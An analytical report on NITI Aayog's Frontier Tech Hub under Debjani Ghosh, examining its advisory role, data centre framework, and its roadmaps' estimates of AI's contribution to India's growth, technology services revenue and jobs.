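# Debjani Ghosh and NITI Aayog's Frontier Tech Hub on AI in India

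## What is the Frontier Tech Hub, and how did Debjani Ghosh come to lead it?

The NITI Frontier Tech Hub is a small unit of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. It studies artificial intelligence, quantum technology, biotechnology and other new technologies, and writes long-range action plans, which it calls roadmaps, for ministries, states and companies. It says it aims to help India become a developed country by 2047, a goal the government calls Viksit Bharat ("developed India"). Its AI roadmaps cover economic growth, the technology services that Indian firms sell abroad, jobs, and informal work. Debjani Ghosh leads the hub as Chief Architect. She previously ran Intel's South Asian business and then Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology companies.

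### What the hub can and cannot do

The government founded NITI Aayog in 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, which had drawn up the country's five-year plans. NITI Aayog is an advisory body, and its influence comes largely from its members. The prime minister chairs it. In July 2024 the Cabinet Secretariat (2024) listed the economist Suman Bery as vice chair, along with four full-time members and ex officio members who included the ministers of defence and home affairs. The membership has since changed. One new member is Abhay Karandikar, an electrical engineer known for research on mobile networks. Business Today's *Meet Abhay Karandikar* (2026), published in September, describes his path to the post.

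The hub is advisory, like its parent think tank, NITI Aayog. NITI Aayog's web page *NITI Frontier Tech Hub* describes a unit that brings together experts from government, industry and universities, assesses technologies and designs strategies. The hub is also supposed to show useful applications in health, farming and education, and to work with states and departments to spread them. The page mentions no budget for the hub and no power to make rules, approve spending or direct a ministry. The hub's first operating principle is to be a "trusted partner" to departments and states, and departments are free to ignore its advice.

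The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (the IT ministry), not the hub, is responsible for digital and AI policy. It also oversees the IndiaAI Mission, a funded programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024. NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat*, the hub's growth roadmap, puts the mission's budget at more than 10,000 crore rupees (100 billion rupees, or about $1.2 billion) over five years. The mission plans to supply more than 38,000 graphics processors through a shared network, develop language models for India, open a platform of public datasets, and set up AI and data laboratories in smaller cities. Start-ups that want cheap computing power apply to the mission, and the hub can recommend that the mission buy more of it. In keeping with this advisory role, the roadmap lists many of its proposals under the phrase "India could consider the following options".

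The hub has access to senior government figures. Two cabinet ministers, Nirmala Sitharaman (finance) and Ashwini Vaishnaw (IT), launched the growth roadmap in September 2025, together with the IT ministry's most senior civil servant. By Ghosh's account, the hub also sends the Prime Minister's Office a scan every six months of the technologies likely to matter over the next five to ten years. The scan covers more than fifty technologies. The hub studies about eight of them closely, choosing them by how much they could add to growth, how much they matter to national resilience (defence, food, health, water), and whether they would strengthen India's position in negotiations with other countries. Ghosh has said that the hub also gave the armed forces a roadmap on national security that it did not publish.

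### From Intel and Nasscom to NITI Aayog

Ghosh earned an MBA in marketing at the SP Jain Institute of Management and Research, began her career at Intel and became its managing director for South Asia. She led Nasscom from 2018 to 2024. In that role she worked with the government on Future Skills, a large retraining programme for technology workers, and kept the industry running through the pandemic, which she later counted among the job's main challenges.

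Ghosh moved into government gradually and seems to have held roles at both Nasscom and NITI Aayog for a time. Her Nasscom term ran to November 2024, but the trade news site Storyboard18 already called her a Distinguished Fellow at NITI Aayog when it reported her departure, before a reshuffle set for 1 October 2024. In the same report, Ghosh said she was "super excited" about her work there. The fellowship therefore began before October 2024, though no public announcement gives the exact date. NITI Aayog has used the title before to bring in people from outside government. Bar and Bench, a legal news site, reported that the tax lawyer V. Lakshmikumaran was appointed as one of four distinguished fellows for a one-year term. Ghosh still held her fellowship on 17 November 2026, according to *AI era demands leadership as mission focused on human benefit* (IANS, 2026), a news agency report on a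 speech she gave in New Delhi. If her first term was also one year, NITI Aayog has renewed it at least once.

The hub's own origins are almost as unclear. It existed by December 2024, when it published the first issue of its quarterly, NITI Aayog's *Future Front* (2025), with a foreword by Ghosh that refers to the hub's charter. (The cover is dated December 2025, evidently by mistake, since the section on AI is dated December 2024 and the second issue followed in March 2025.) The hub was introduced publicly later, in a statement carried as SMEStreet's *NITI Aayog Launches Frontier Tech Hub for India's Tech Transformation*, which presented it as an "Action Tank" on the day it released a paper on quantum computing and national security. The state broadcaster's report, News On AIR's *NITI Ayog releases strategic paper on implication of quantum computing* (2025), dates that release to 5 March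 2025. That is the best single date for the launch, though the hub had already been at work for some months.

### The team and its tools

Ghosh has a staff of twelve. Two lead architects, one of them a lieutenant colonel, work directly below her. The others are five consultants, four junior staff whom NITI Aayog classes as young professionals, and a programme architect on secondment from industry. A team of that size cannot run projects across a country of 1.4 billion people, and most of its tools are ways of getting other people to do so.

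The best known is the Frontier Tech Repository, an online collection of cases in which states, start-ups or institutions have put a new technology into practice. It opened on 15 September 2025, the same day as the growth roadmap, with more than 200 cases in agriculture, healthcare, education and national security, according to Governance Now's *NITI Aayog deploys AI to navigate the way to Viksit Bharat* (2025). For each case, NITI Aayog promises to describe the problem, the technology and the partners who delivered it, the measured outcome, and how other states could copy it.

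B.V.R. Subrahmanyam, then NITI Aayog's chief executive, announced two further schemes at the launch. Under Frontier 50, NITI Aayog helps 50 "aspirational" districts or blocks (places the government has identified as lagging on basics such as health and schooling) choose cases from the repository and try them locally. The aim is to reach everyone entitled to a service sooner, a goal Indian policymakers call "saturation". The NITI Frontier Tech Impact Awards recognise three states that use technology well in government, education, health or livelihoods, and give them support to expand what worked.

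The repository is weak evidence of how well the projects work, because it leaves out failures and the people reporting success are often those who ran the project. NITI Aayog describes it as a collection of "proven" uses and invites states, start-ups and innovators to contribute their own stories. The hub built it with The Better India, a website devoted to encouraging news. The website introduced the repository with the story of a 16-year-old in Rajasthan whose mathematics marks rose after his school brought in an AI tutor. The tutor may well have helped, but he also practised steadily, and a single pupil's case cannot show what the same practice would have achieved without the software.

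Frontier 50 could provide a better test, because it shows whether methods that worked in one district work in another. There is still little public evidence from it. *NITI Aayog unveils AI roadmap for 50 aspirational blocks*, in The Assam Tribune, reports that officials at a workshop for the scheme heard about PadhaiWithAI, a programme credited with improving Class 10 mathematics results in Tonk district, and about Sindhudurg, presented as India's first fully AI-enabled district. Both claims concern places that had already adopted the technology. The scheme's worth depends on the districts that copy them, so the useful figures would be those districts' results before and after, compared with results in similar districts that did not take part.

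### The data centre framework

In October 2026 the hub published a framework that state governments can use to judge proposals for data centres. These buildings house the servers that run AI and cloud services, and they need a lot of electricity and, depending on how the operator cools them, a lot of water. India's data centre capacity grew from about 375 megawatts in 2020 to roughly 1.5 gigawatts, according to the official statement in IANS's *NITI Aayog unveils data‑centre evaluation framework to guide states on sustainable growth* (2026). The central government has encouraged this growth with a tax holiday until 2047 for eligible foreign cloud companies that use data centres in India, and states compete for the investment.

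The hub groups the questions a state should ask a developer under five headings: power, water and cooling, site and environment, economic and strategic value, and policy and implementation. According to Business Standard's *States must assess resource needs before approving data centres* (2026), a state should work out the project's total electricity demand, allow for later expansion, and settle who pays for upgrading the grid. It should also prepare a seasonal water balance for the whole catchment over 20 to 30 years, comparing supply from rivers, groundwater, city systems and treated wastewater with demand from competing users, especially farmers. The project should not reduce the supply to existing users or, where water is already scarce, put further strain on fresh water.

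The hub also wants states to prepare zones in advance, with clear land title and room to grow, and to favour places rich in renewable energy where that avoids the need for long transmission lines. Each state would estimate a project's net economic contribution and weigh it against the incentives, land and infrastructure the public provides. States would tie incentives to measurable results and separate "colocation", in which the operator rents out space and power for other firms' machines, from centres that sell computing itself. In exchange, developers would get approvals within fixed times through a digital single-window system, according to Hindustan Times' *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework, asks states to ensure sustainability* (2026).

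Rediff's *Why NITI Aayog Wants Data Centres Treated As Strategic Infrastructure* (2026) described a change in attitude towards data centres, which should be treated less as investment announcements and more as strategic infrastructure, planned for like power stations. Karandikar, commenting as a member of NITI Aayog, added that India should use the investment to build up its own research and its share of the supply chain.

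The advice is sensible but not binding. The hub says states can apply the principles "in line with their priorities, resource availability and development objectives". This is a weakness because states compete for projects. A state that spends a year on a water balance may lose the project to a neighbour that skipped the exercise, and the hub cannot penalise the neighbour and has no money to reward the careful state.

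### Who writes the roadmaps

The hub has thirteen people and works with outside organisations and experts to produce its sector plans for the Indian economy. The consultancy McKinsey & Company supplied analysis for the growth roadmap, and Ghosh thanks it in her foreword. An expert council of ten gave guidance, and industry specialists contributed on points of detail. According to Outlook Business' *NITI Aayog's Frontier Tech Hub Rolls Out Roadmap for Leadership*, the hub worked in much the same way on its plan for advanced manufacturing, made with the Confederation of Indian Industry (CII, a business lobby), the consultancy Deloitte and a council of industry leaders. The hub has also published a roadmap on quantum technology and, with the Indian Institute of Science, a primer on ultra-thin "2D" materials.

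One objection to the growth roadmap is that several of its advisers' firms would stand to gain from the options it offers. Two of the ten members of its council are partners at McKinsey or its research arm. The others are the chairman of Tata Sons, the chief executive of the carmaker Mahindra & Mahindra, the chief economist of Axis Bank, the founder of two consumer internet companies, a partner in a law firm, the director general of CII, and one serving and one former NITI Aayog official. No member is listed as coming from a trade union, a consumer group or a university. NITI Aayog singles out banking, manufacturing, pharmaceuticals and cars for attention, and its options include tax deductions for employers who train staff in AI, six to eight testing parks for self-driving vehicles, and a tenfold expansion of biotech parks. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and a 2023 McKinsey report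 is the roadmap's source for how much AI could be worth to the world economy.

The hub's partner on its March 2025 quantum paper was the Data Security Council of India, which Nasscom set up. Ghosh had left Nasscom only a few months before the paper came out.

The hub is open about this and prints the names of the people it consulted, so readers can allow for their interests. "Partnership Led" is one of its three operating principles, which makes sense because the people who know why a bank's fraud model fails, or what slows down a drug trial, mostly work for banks and drug companies. Twelve generalists in Delhi would write a worse plan without them. Besides people from industry, the specialists consulted on the growth roadmap included two senior officials of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank.

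This is a good argument for asking companies for help, but it does less to justify letting McKinsey both provide the analysis and hold a fifth of the seats on the council that guides the work. A couple of university economists with no clients in the field could have challenged the numbers at little cost.

The hub does more than pass on what business wants, though. Industry also contributed to its data centre framework, along with the IT ministry, the power ministry and the government's department for industrial promotion, but the hub still told states to protect farmers' water and check whether a developer's subsidies are worth the cost. The mix of contributors may partly explain this. The power ministry has to answer for the grid when a data centre overloads it, and the growth roadmap's council had no such counterweight to industry.

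## How much could AI add to India's growth, by the hub's reckoning?

By the hub's reckoning, AI could make India's economy $1.1–1.4 trillion larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be. That total is the sum of three estimates in the growth roadmap, each a share of the gap between the growth rate the hub expects for India and the rate the government wants.

NITI Aayog starts from a gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year) of $3.6 trillion in 2024. Growth of 5.7% a year, which it calls India's current rate, would bring GDP to $6.6 trillion by 2035. The 8% a year that the government's Viksit Bharat goal requires would bring it to about $8.3 trillion. The difference is $1.7 trillion, and the hub divides most of it among three "levers":

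| Lever | Share of the gap | Value in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Industries adopt AI | 30–35% | $510–595 billion |
| AI in research and development | 20–30% | $340–510 billion |
| Technology services | 15–20% | $255–340 billion |
| Total | 65–85% | $1.1–1.4 trillion |

Even if all three levers had their full effect, India would grow by 7.2–7.6% a year, short of 8%. Other sources of growth would have to close the remaining gap of $255 billion to $595 billion.

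The roadmap also claims, more ambitiously, that India could capture 10–15% of the $17–26 trillion that McKinsey expects AI to add to the world economy, or $1.7–3.9 trillion. The hub's estimates for its three levers add up to less than $1.7 trillion, so they are a better guide to what it thinks AI can do.

### How the hub values AI adoption

The first lever has the most detailed model. The modellers divided the work of 16 sectors into about 850 occupations and more than 2,100 activities, because AI usually takes over some parts of a job before others. For each activity, they estimated when technology could match a worker in the top quarter, how long a usable product would take to build, and whether it would pay for itself. Low wages in India make automation less likely to pay for itself.

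From this, the McKinsey Global Institute's model gives an adoption rate for each sector in 2035, with early, middle and late versions. The hub then built a moderate scenario, in which sectors start later and adopt AI slowly, and an accelerated one, in which they move to an earlier adoption curve. The published $500–600 billion comes from the accelerated scenario, although the hub acknowledges that India has been slow to adopt AI.

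The modellers next estimated how adoption would affect GDP. They divided each sector's 2022 output by its employment to get output per worker. They used the adoption rate to work out how many workers AI would replace, then assumed that those people would find other work in the same sector and produce as much as before.

Suppose a sector has 100 workers who each produce $10,000 a year, or $1 million in all. By 2035 AI does a fifth of the work. The 20 workers it frees produce another $200,000 elsewhere in the sector, so output rises by 20%, or about 1.4% a year over the 13 years from 2022. The modellers add a similar boost to the growth they already expect in each sector and apply the combined rate to the sector's 2024 output. For India as a whole, the $500–600 billion amounts to 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year.

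### What happens if displaced workers do not find new jobs

In that example, the whole gain comes from the 20 workers who found other work. If none of them had, the sector would produce the same $1 million with fewer people, and the calculated gain would be zero. If only half had, the gain would be half as large, and the same rate across the economy would cut the hub's estimate to roughly $250–300 billion.

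NITI Aayog allows for redeployed workers being up to 20% less productive than before. But it makes no allowance for a bank clerk who ends up running a street stall, or for people who stay unemployed. Lasting unemployment therefore cannot lower the total.

Full redeployment is a fair starting assumption for an estimate of what AI makes possible. People displaced by machines have usually found other work, eleven years is a fairly long time, and some workers may move to sectors where they produce more than before. The assumption is much weaker as a forecast. The hub itself warns at the end of the roadmap that AI will displace many clerical, routine and low-skill jobs and that India must find these people work, but its calculation does not allow for some of them remaining out of work.

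The extra output also needs buyers if it is to add to GDP. The hub accepts this in its chapter on manufacturing, where it writes that productivity gains will achieve little unless trade policy and demand keep pace.

### Banking and manufacturing

The hub examines two sectors closely, and expects AI adoption to add $50–55 billion in financial services and $85–100 billion in manufacturing. Together these make up only about a quarter of the gains it expects from adoption, so most of the gains have to come from sectors such as construction and retail, for which the roadmap has no detailed plan.

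The largest change in banking would be in lending. Many Indians have no credit history, and a model that also uses cash flow, utility bills and sales tax records could estimate whether they can repay. The hub proposes a shared store of such data, which banks could use with the borrower's consent, and "sandboxes" in which they could test credit and fraud models under supervision. Smaller lenders would rent computing power from a common pool. Banks would keep inventories of their AI systems for the regulator, and outside auditors would check the high-risk ones. The main obstacle is old software, which the hub expects many banks to spend years reworking before AI tools fit their core systems.

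For manufacturing, it proposes industrial parks that put factories next to computing laboratories and robot test zones. A "Manufacturing Data Grid", modelled on a German scheme, would let carmakers, suppliers and start-ups exchange production data. An online marketplace would rent out AI tools for tasks such as spotting faulty parts or saving energy, so small factories would not have to build their own. Small suppliers matter because a large manufacturer cannot track its whole supply chain if half its suppliers still keep records on paper.

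### The estimate for research and development

The argument for the second lever is that AI makes invention cheaper. A new drug can cost $1–2 billion to develop and a new electric vehicle platform $1–1.5 billion, which has kept many Indian firms out. (The hub took the drug figure from a 2018 World Economic Forum article about blockchain.)

To put a value on this, the hub chose 18 fast-growing industries, or "arenas", including semiconductors, cloud services and biopharma. It estimated their revenue at $640–750 billion in 2023 and projected $3.6–4.5 trillion in 2035. Revenue includes the cost of materials and services bought from other firms, which GDP excludes, so the hub converted the increase into GDP and got $1.4–1.9 trillion. It then picked ten arenas where it considers AI the main source of growth, worth $380–660 billion, and attributed $280–475 billion of that to AI.

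The roadmap does not explain the most important parts of its method. Its text gives no conversion factors for individual industries, though overall they work out at about a half. It also doesn't explain why it attributes nearly three-quarters of the growth in the ten arenas to AI. India would have made more semiconductors and car parts by 2035 in any case, and the 5.7% growth path already includes some of that. The adoption estimate counts only what AI adds beyond this path, but the research estimate starts from 2023 revenue, and readers cannot tell whether the last step removes the growth that would have happened anyway. The result, $280–475 billion, is 16–28% of the gap, slightly less than the 20–30% that the hub presents as a minimum.

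Drug discovery shows how the lever is supposed to work. AI designs candidate molecules and predicts how they will behave, so chemists make and test fewer. NITI Aayog cites McKinsey estimates that this could shorten discovery by 60–80% and cut research costs by 20–30%. NITI Aayog also expects 5–15% better success rates in clinical trials, because India's genetic diversity would help researchers find the patients who respond best. Indian firms would license some drugs part-way through development and take others from the first molecule to the market, launching 90–110 by 2034. The hub values all this at $5–8 billion.

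Its other example is carmaking, where engineers can train an AI model to imitate a slow physics simulation and then test a part in milliseconds instead of hours or days. By 2035 this could be worth $4–6 billion a year to parts makers, with another $1.5–2 billion from software subscriptions in vehicles. Even if the drug figure is also annual, the worked examples total at most $16 billion, less than 4% of what the lever is meant to deliver.

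### India already grows faster than the baseline

The 5.7% baseline looks too low. The Press Information Bureau's *India's GDP Performance* (2026), an official release from September, puts growth after inflation at 7.3% in the year to March 2024, 7.2% the year after and 7.8% in the year to March 2026. Xinhua's *India's GDP grows 7.9 pct in Q2 FY2026-27* (2026) puts growth at 7.9% in the first half of the current financial year.

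Forecasters expect slightly less. The Reserve Bank of India predicts 7.1% for the year to March 2027, as The Straits Times' *India’s GDP growth beats forecasts as consumers keep spending* (2026) reported, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects 7.0% for 2026, according to IANS's *IMF raises India's growth forecast to 7 pc* (2026). Both forecasts are still well above the hub's baseline, and small differences compound over eleven years:

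| Baseline growth | GDP in 2035 | Gap to $8.3 trillion | Share of the gap filled by $500–600 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | $6.6 trillion | $1.7 trillion | 29–35% |
| 6.5% | $7.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 45–54% |
| 7.0% | $7.6 trillion | $0.7 trillion | 69–83% |
| 7.8% | $8.2 trillion | $0.1 trillion | all of it, several times over |

A higher baseline would leave the hub's $500–600 billion estimate about the same or raise it a little, because the hub adds AI's contribution on top of the growth it expects anyway. But India would need AI less to reach its 8% growth target. In his foreword, Subrahmanyam, then NITI Aayog's chief executive, wrote that India has "no option" but to raise productivity significantly if it is to reach 8%, and that AI could be decisive. If baseline growth is 7%, AI adoption alone could close most of the gap, but if it is 7.8%, India would almost reach the target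 without AI.

A few strong years do not guarantee eleven years of strong growth, though, and countries tend to slow down as they grow richer. The hub also did not have these numbers, because the statistics ministry has revised its figures since the roadmap came out. A baseline of 6.5% or 7% would be easier to defend than 5.7% or 7.8%.

Changes in the exchange rate also affect progress towards targets set in dollars. The IMF put India's GDP at $3.92 trillion for 2025–26, according to the Free Press Journal's *India’s Economy Soars To $3.92 Trillion, Ranks Sixth Globally* (2026). That is ahead of the hub's 5.7% path, but the figure includes inflation. In October, the news site Moneycontrol Hindi (2026) reported that the weak rupee could make India a year late in reaching its goal of a $5 trillion economy, despite fast growth.

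### Old inputs and newer AI

The hub's model, published in September 2025, uses employment data from 2022, industry revenues from 2023 and a McKinsey report on generative AI from June 2023. AI has improved a great deal since then, and by late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The model allows for future progress, but AI will probably be able to take over programming or office work sooner than was estimated in 2023.

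This could push the total up, since more activities would qualify for automation by 2035. Other inputs have changed less. A bank with a thirty-year-old core system still has to replace it, and a small factory without digital records has little for AI to work on. Faster AI also leaves displaced workers less time to find new jobs, the one harm the model cannot account for. If the hub updated only the adoption rates, its estimate would rise even if unemployment rose too. The hub calls the roadmap a first version and promises periodic revisions. A revision would be more useful if it also varied the share of displaced workers who find new jobs.

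### The technology services target

The third lever has its own roadmap, NITI Aayog's *India's Technology Services* (2026), published in February. The industry earns about $265 billion a year, and the hub wants it to earn $750–850 billion by 2035. That requires growth of 11–12% a year over ten years. The hub dates the $265 billion to 2024, which gives the industry eleven years, and says it needs growth of "10%+". Recent growth has been 4–5% a year, and the industry last grew by more than 10% a year during the pandemic, when companies everywhere were moving their work online.

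AI is part of the reason for the slowdown. Indian firms have mostly charged clients for engineers' hours, and those hours fall when AI writes and tests the code. The hub wants firms to aim for efficiency gains of 70% or more, but a firm that needed 70% fewer hours and still charged by the hour would lose 70% of its income from that work. The hub therefore advises firms to charge for results and to turn work they do repeatedly into products they can sell many times. It also wants them to spend 1–2% of revenue on research, not counting custom work for a single client.

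It proposes five sources of growth, or "plays". The largest, worth $40–50 billion in 2035, is agentic AI, meaning software agents that work alongside people in clients' finance, legal and other departments, or modernise clients' old programs. Software products would bring in $20–25 billion, from a low base, since India has only 1–3% of the world market for software sold by subscription. Data centres and data services would add $10–15 billion. Engineering research for foreign companies and services for fields such as space and biotechnology would together add $25–35 billion. The fifth play is to serve Indian customers, for example with AI agents that speak Indian languages. The hub values it at $40–60 billion but spreads that across the other four.

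Together the plays come to $100–120 billion, about a fifth of the extra revenue the target requires. The hub expects the existing business to add another $150–180 billion if it keeps growing at 4–5% a year, but that rate is optimistic if AI cuts the hours firms can bill. Together, these additions would bring the industry to $500–580 billion, leaving $250–300 billion with no identified source. The hub marks this shortfall in its chart but also writes that the five plays could deliver the government's aspiration, which by its own figures they could not.

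This weakens the growth roadmap too, because its third lever requires technology services to add $255–340 billion. If they added only the $100–120 billion from the five plays, the three levers would close 56–72% of the original gap instead of 65–85%, even if all that revenue counted as GDP. The roadmap may also count some money twice, since cloud services, cybersecurity and AI software are in both the second and third levers.

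The two roadmaps seem to assume different sizes for India's economy in 2035. The hub wants technology services to bring in $750–850 billion that year, or 7–8% of GDP, which implies a GDP of nearly $10.7 trillion, far more than the $8.3 trillion in the growth roadmap. The most likely explanation is that the later technology services roadmap includes inflation and the growth roadmap does not. In that case the revenue target is less demanding than it looks, but the dollar figures in the two roadmaps cannot simply be added together.

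Salunke (2025), in *AI and the Future of India's Technology Services Industry*, reviews the roadmap mostly favourably for IMPRI, an Indian policy research institute. (The journal issue is dated July–December 2025, before the roadmap came out.) Most of the review is summary. Salunke's one real reservation is that success will depend more on disciplined execution than on the vision. Salunke mentions both the $250–300 billion gap and the $100–120 billion from the five plays, but doesn't note that the gap remains after the plays.

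The hub partly addresses execution. It proposes a single online system for the approvals a technology firm needs from central, state and city authorities, with enforceable deadlines and automatic escalation when an office misses one. It also suggests that the IT ministry and the department for industrial promotion lead trade missions with industry associations to help smaller firms find customers in Japan, Germany and the Middle East. But it sets no revenue milestones before 2035, and Ghosh describes the document as a shared reference "rather than a prescriptive blueprint". Much is also outside India's control. Almost 60% of the industry's exports go to the United States, where visas for Indian engineers have become more expensive.

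## What does the hub expect AI to do to jobs in India?

India could have 6 million technology jobs in 2031 or 10 million, according to NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, which the hub published in October 2025 with Nasscom and the consultancy BCG. A month earlier, the hub's growth model had assumed that everyone whom AI displaces would find other work in the same sector. The jobs roadmap allows for the possibility that they will not. It makes a similar forecast for customer service, meaning the staff who answer calls and messages on behalf of companies:

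| | Jobs in 2023 | 2031, low scenario | 2031, high scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Customer service | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

The hub thinks the outcome depends on how quickly companies, universities and the government act.

The forecast covers about 10 million people, or 2% of India's workers. The roadmap also states that technology services employ 13% of the workforce, which cannot be right because that would be about 70 million people. The hub's companion roadmap on informal work, NITI Aayog's *AI for Inclusive Societal Development*, counts 490 million informal workers, or about 90% of the labour force, which implies a total of roughly 545 million.

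### Where the "4 million new jobs" come from

Ghosh writes in her foreword that the technology sector could lose 1.5 million jobs by 2031 or create up to 4 million. NITI Aayog's press release, which LatestLY carried, also mentioned up to 4 million new jobs within five years, and the number appeared in headlines such as Outlook Money's *India At AI Crossroads*.

The body of the roadmap puts the number of jobs India can add lower, at 2 million, which fits a rise from 7.5–8 million to 10 million. Customer service would add at most 1.1 million, so even the two sectors together fall short of 4 million. The 4 million figure most likely comes from the gap between the two technology scenarios, 6 million and 10 million.

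Ghosh therefore measures the loss from the number of jobs in 2023, but the gain from the lower number left in the bad scenario. If both are measured from 2023, the choice is between losing 1.5–2 million technology jobs and gaining 2–2.5 million.

### How the forecast works

The hub expects the technology industry's revenue to grow by 3–9% a year. It expects revenue per full-time worker to grow by 5–8% a year, because of AI and because firms will employ a more skilled mix of people. Headcount rises only if total revenue grows faster than revenue per worker. If total revenue rises by 3% in a year and revenue per worker by 8%, the industry needs 4.6% fewer people.

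Eight years of such changes, starting from the 2023 headcount, give these results:

| Revenue growth per year | Price growth per worker per year | Technology jobs in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (lowest) | 8% (highest) | 5.1–5.5 million |
| 4.5% (recent rate) | 6.5% (middle) | 6.4–6.9 million |
| 6% (middle) | 6.5% (middle) | 7.2–7.7 million |
| 9% (highest) | 5% (lowest) | 10.1–10.8 million |

The extremes are close to the published 6 million and 10 million, so the hub probably used a similar calculation with slightly milder assumptions at the low end. With both rates in the middle of their ranges, India would have slightly fewer technology jobs in 2031 than in 2023. At the industry's recent revenue growth of 4–5% a year, the number of jobs would hold steady at best. The high scenario requires revenue to grow about twice as fast as it does now.

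Four months later, the hub's technology services roadmap set a revenue target that requires growth of 11–12% a year, faster than the 9% in the jobs roadmap's most hopeful case. The jobs roadmap's 3–9% range is for IT services, while the revenue target also includes software products, engineering research and data centres. But if IT services grew by 9% at most, those other businesses would have to grow by well over 12% a year to meet the target. The hub should have explained why it expected so much more in February than in October.

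The headcount is also loosely defined. The jobs roadmap says in one place that the industry itself employs the 7.5–8 million people, and in another that the number includes technology staff in other sectors. The hub says it extended its estimates to those staff, but the method suits them less well because a bank's own programmers do not bring in revenue that can be divided by their number.

### Junior testers and first-line support

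The hub expects the largest losses in the industry's junior roles. According to the roadmap, AI can easily do the work of a junior software tester, who writes and runs test cases, manages test data and checks that changes have not broken existing features. The hub believes AI could already replace first-line support agents, who sort requests, set up accounts, install software and fix connection problems. Testers who analyse requirements or look for unusual cases are safer, as are support engineers who handle the problems that first-line staff pass on. The hub also warns that firms may hire fewer entry-level programmers. It expects much less change in running networks and infrastructure, where it estimates a productivity gain of less than 10%.

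The main evidence is BCG's review of more than 35 client accounts piloting AI tools. Productivity rose by 15–25% in coding, documentation and testing, but only by 0–10% in gathering requirements and deployment. The overall gain was 10–20%, though it could reach 50–60% for a simple program such as a dashboard. The roadmap does not describe how BCG chose the accounts or measured the gains, and BCG sells advice on adopting AI.

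A gain of 10–20% is also small beside the forecast, in which the price per worker grows by 5–8% a year, or 48–85% over eight years. Better skills (and inflation, if the hub included it) would account for part of that, but the low scenario still relies on AI improving well beyond what BCG saw. Coding agents have improved a great deal since the pilots, so the pilots are a poor guide to what clients will pay for in 2031. If the price per worker rose by 12% a year and revenue by 5%, India would have fewer than 5 million technology jobs by then. But cheaper software could lead clients to order much more of it, which would raise revenue growth and save some jobs.

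The case for new jobs relies mostly on examples. The roadmap lists prompt engineers, ethical AI specialists, analysts who study customers' emotions and "neurohaptic engineers". It also mentions a quantum computing team that grew sevenfold in eight months, but doesn't give the team's original size. Two of its arguments are stronger. Foreign companies keep opening their own technology offices in India, and about 70% of the new ones count AI among their three main hiring needs. In customer service, software that translates speech or softens an accent lets Indian staff take calls that companies used to handle in their home countries. But companies can also use AI voicebots to replace those staff, and the hub lists voicebots among the threats.

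### What has happened to hiring

LinkedIn counted 311,000 AI-related jobs added in India since 2023, and AI engineering roles grew by 51% in a year, according to Business Today's *India added 311,000 AI related jobs since 2023* (2026). The LinkedIn total works out to roughly 100,000 jobs a year and leaves out losses, while the hub's high scenario requires a net gain of 250,000–310,000 technology jobs every year. Growth of 51% a year could close the gap if it lasted. Total headcount is the better measure, because it also reflects the testers and support agents whom firms no longer hire.

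Estimates for the whole country are fairly reassuring. In October, the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported a World Bank finding that AI had affected 4% of Indian jobs, a smaller share than in rich countries. Goldman Sachs expects India to lose fewer jobs than other countries because so much of its work is physical, though AI is increasingly affecting services, according to Business Today's *AI may reshape Indian jobs, but physical work could offer some protection* (2026). Neither finding is much help in judging the hub's forecast, because technology and customer service make up so little of the workforce that losing a quarter of their jobs would change the national total by only half a percent.

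A white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras addresses the question more directly. Deshmukh (2026), a translator in Pune who summarised an article on it from The Hindu, writes that the researchers see the greatest risk for people early in their careers. Junior staff have usually learned judgement by doing routine work, such as resetting passwords, checking basic contracts and writing standard code. If AI does that work, it is unclear how they will learn it. Firms could have juniors supervise AI and correct its mistakes, or hire fewer juniors, and the paper does not settle which they will do. It also notes that existing surveys do not show whether new roles, such as handling the cases AI cannot resolve, are steady jobs or piecework.

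### Ghosh's "human sandwich"

Ghosh is more optimistic than the low scenario in her own roadmap. In *India's AI Ambitions and the Road to Viksit Bharat* (Singh and Ghosh, 2026), a podcast interview for the think tank Carnegie India, she described the future of work as a "human sandwich", a phrase she credited to Dan Shipper. A person sets the task and its limits, AI does most of the work, and a person checks the result and decides what to do with it. She does her own research this way. She argued that if companies follow this model, AI will lead to the "redesign" of jobs rather than their replacement. Workers would also move up to better-paid jobs, because employers pay more for judgement than for routine labour. A small share of people would build AI systems, while a large share of office workers would need to learn how to use them and verify their output.

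The sandwich model describes how people will work, but not how many jobs there will be. Junior testers and programmers now do much of the middle part. If one experienced engineer with AI can produce what used to take a team of five, clients would have to order five times as much to keep all five employed. The model also needs a steady supply of people with good judgement, and the Madras researchers worry about that supply.

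The Tribune's *AI a structural rewrite, not a disruption* reports that when the hub launched its technology services roadmap in February 2026, Ghosh posted on X that every few years someone declares India's technology services industry finished, and that it has always managed to reinvent itself. She told Carnegie India that she was betting on the industry to do so again, provided it moves fast, builds the right skills and charges for outcomes.

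She may well be right about revenue. The past recoveries are weaker evidence about jobs, because firms that charged for engineers' hours had to hire more engineers to grow. A firm that charges for outcomes does not have to, so its revenue could recover without its headcount.

The columnist Shankkar Aiyar expects AI to replace workers, which Ghosh thinks India can avoid. In Aiyar (2026), *AI reads the pink slip. Politicians don't*, he argues that AI takes over tasks first "and jobs follow". His examples include bots that call customers and close loans at Bajaj Finance, an Indian lender. Ghosh comes closer to his view in her foreword, where she accepts that 1.5 million jobs could go, than in her interviews. She and Aiyar disagree mainly about whether firms will use the time AI saves to take on more work or to cut staff. Aiyar seems more likely to be right about routine support and testing,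 because clients have little reason to buy more password resets when the price falls.

### The India AI Talent Mission

The hub's main proposal for reaching the high scenario is an India AI Talent Mission, a national body that would coordinate AI training. Ministries, industry groups and universities now run separate programmes that overlap, and courses are slow to catch up with the technology. The roadmap also cites a Nasscom report that India has half the AI specialists it needs, with demand growing by 25% a year and supply by 15%.

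The mission would have three tasks of its own:

- It would bring AI into schools and undergraduate courses, and pay for more doctoral students. India produces fewer than 500 AI-related PhDs a year, and the IndiaAI Mission's fellowship supports only 100.
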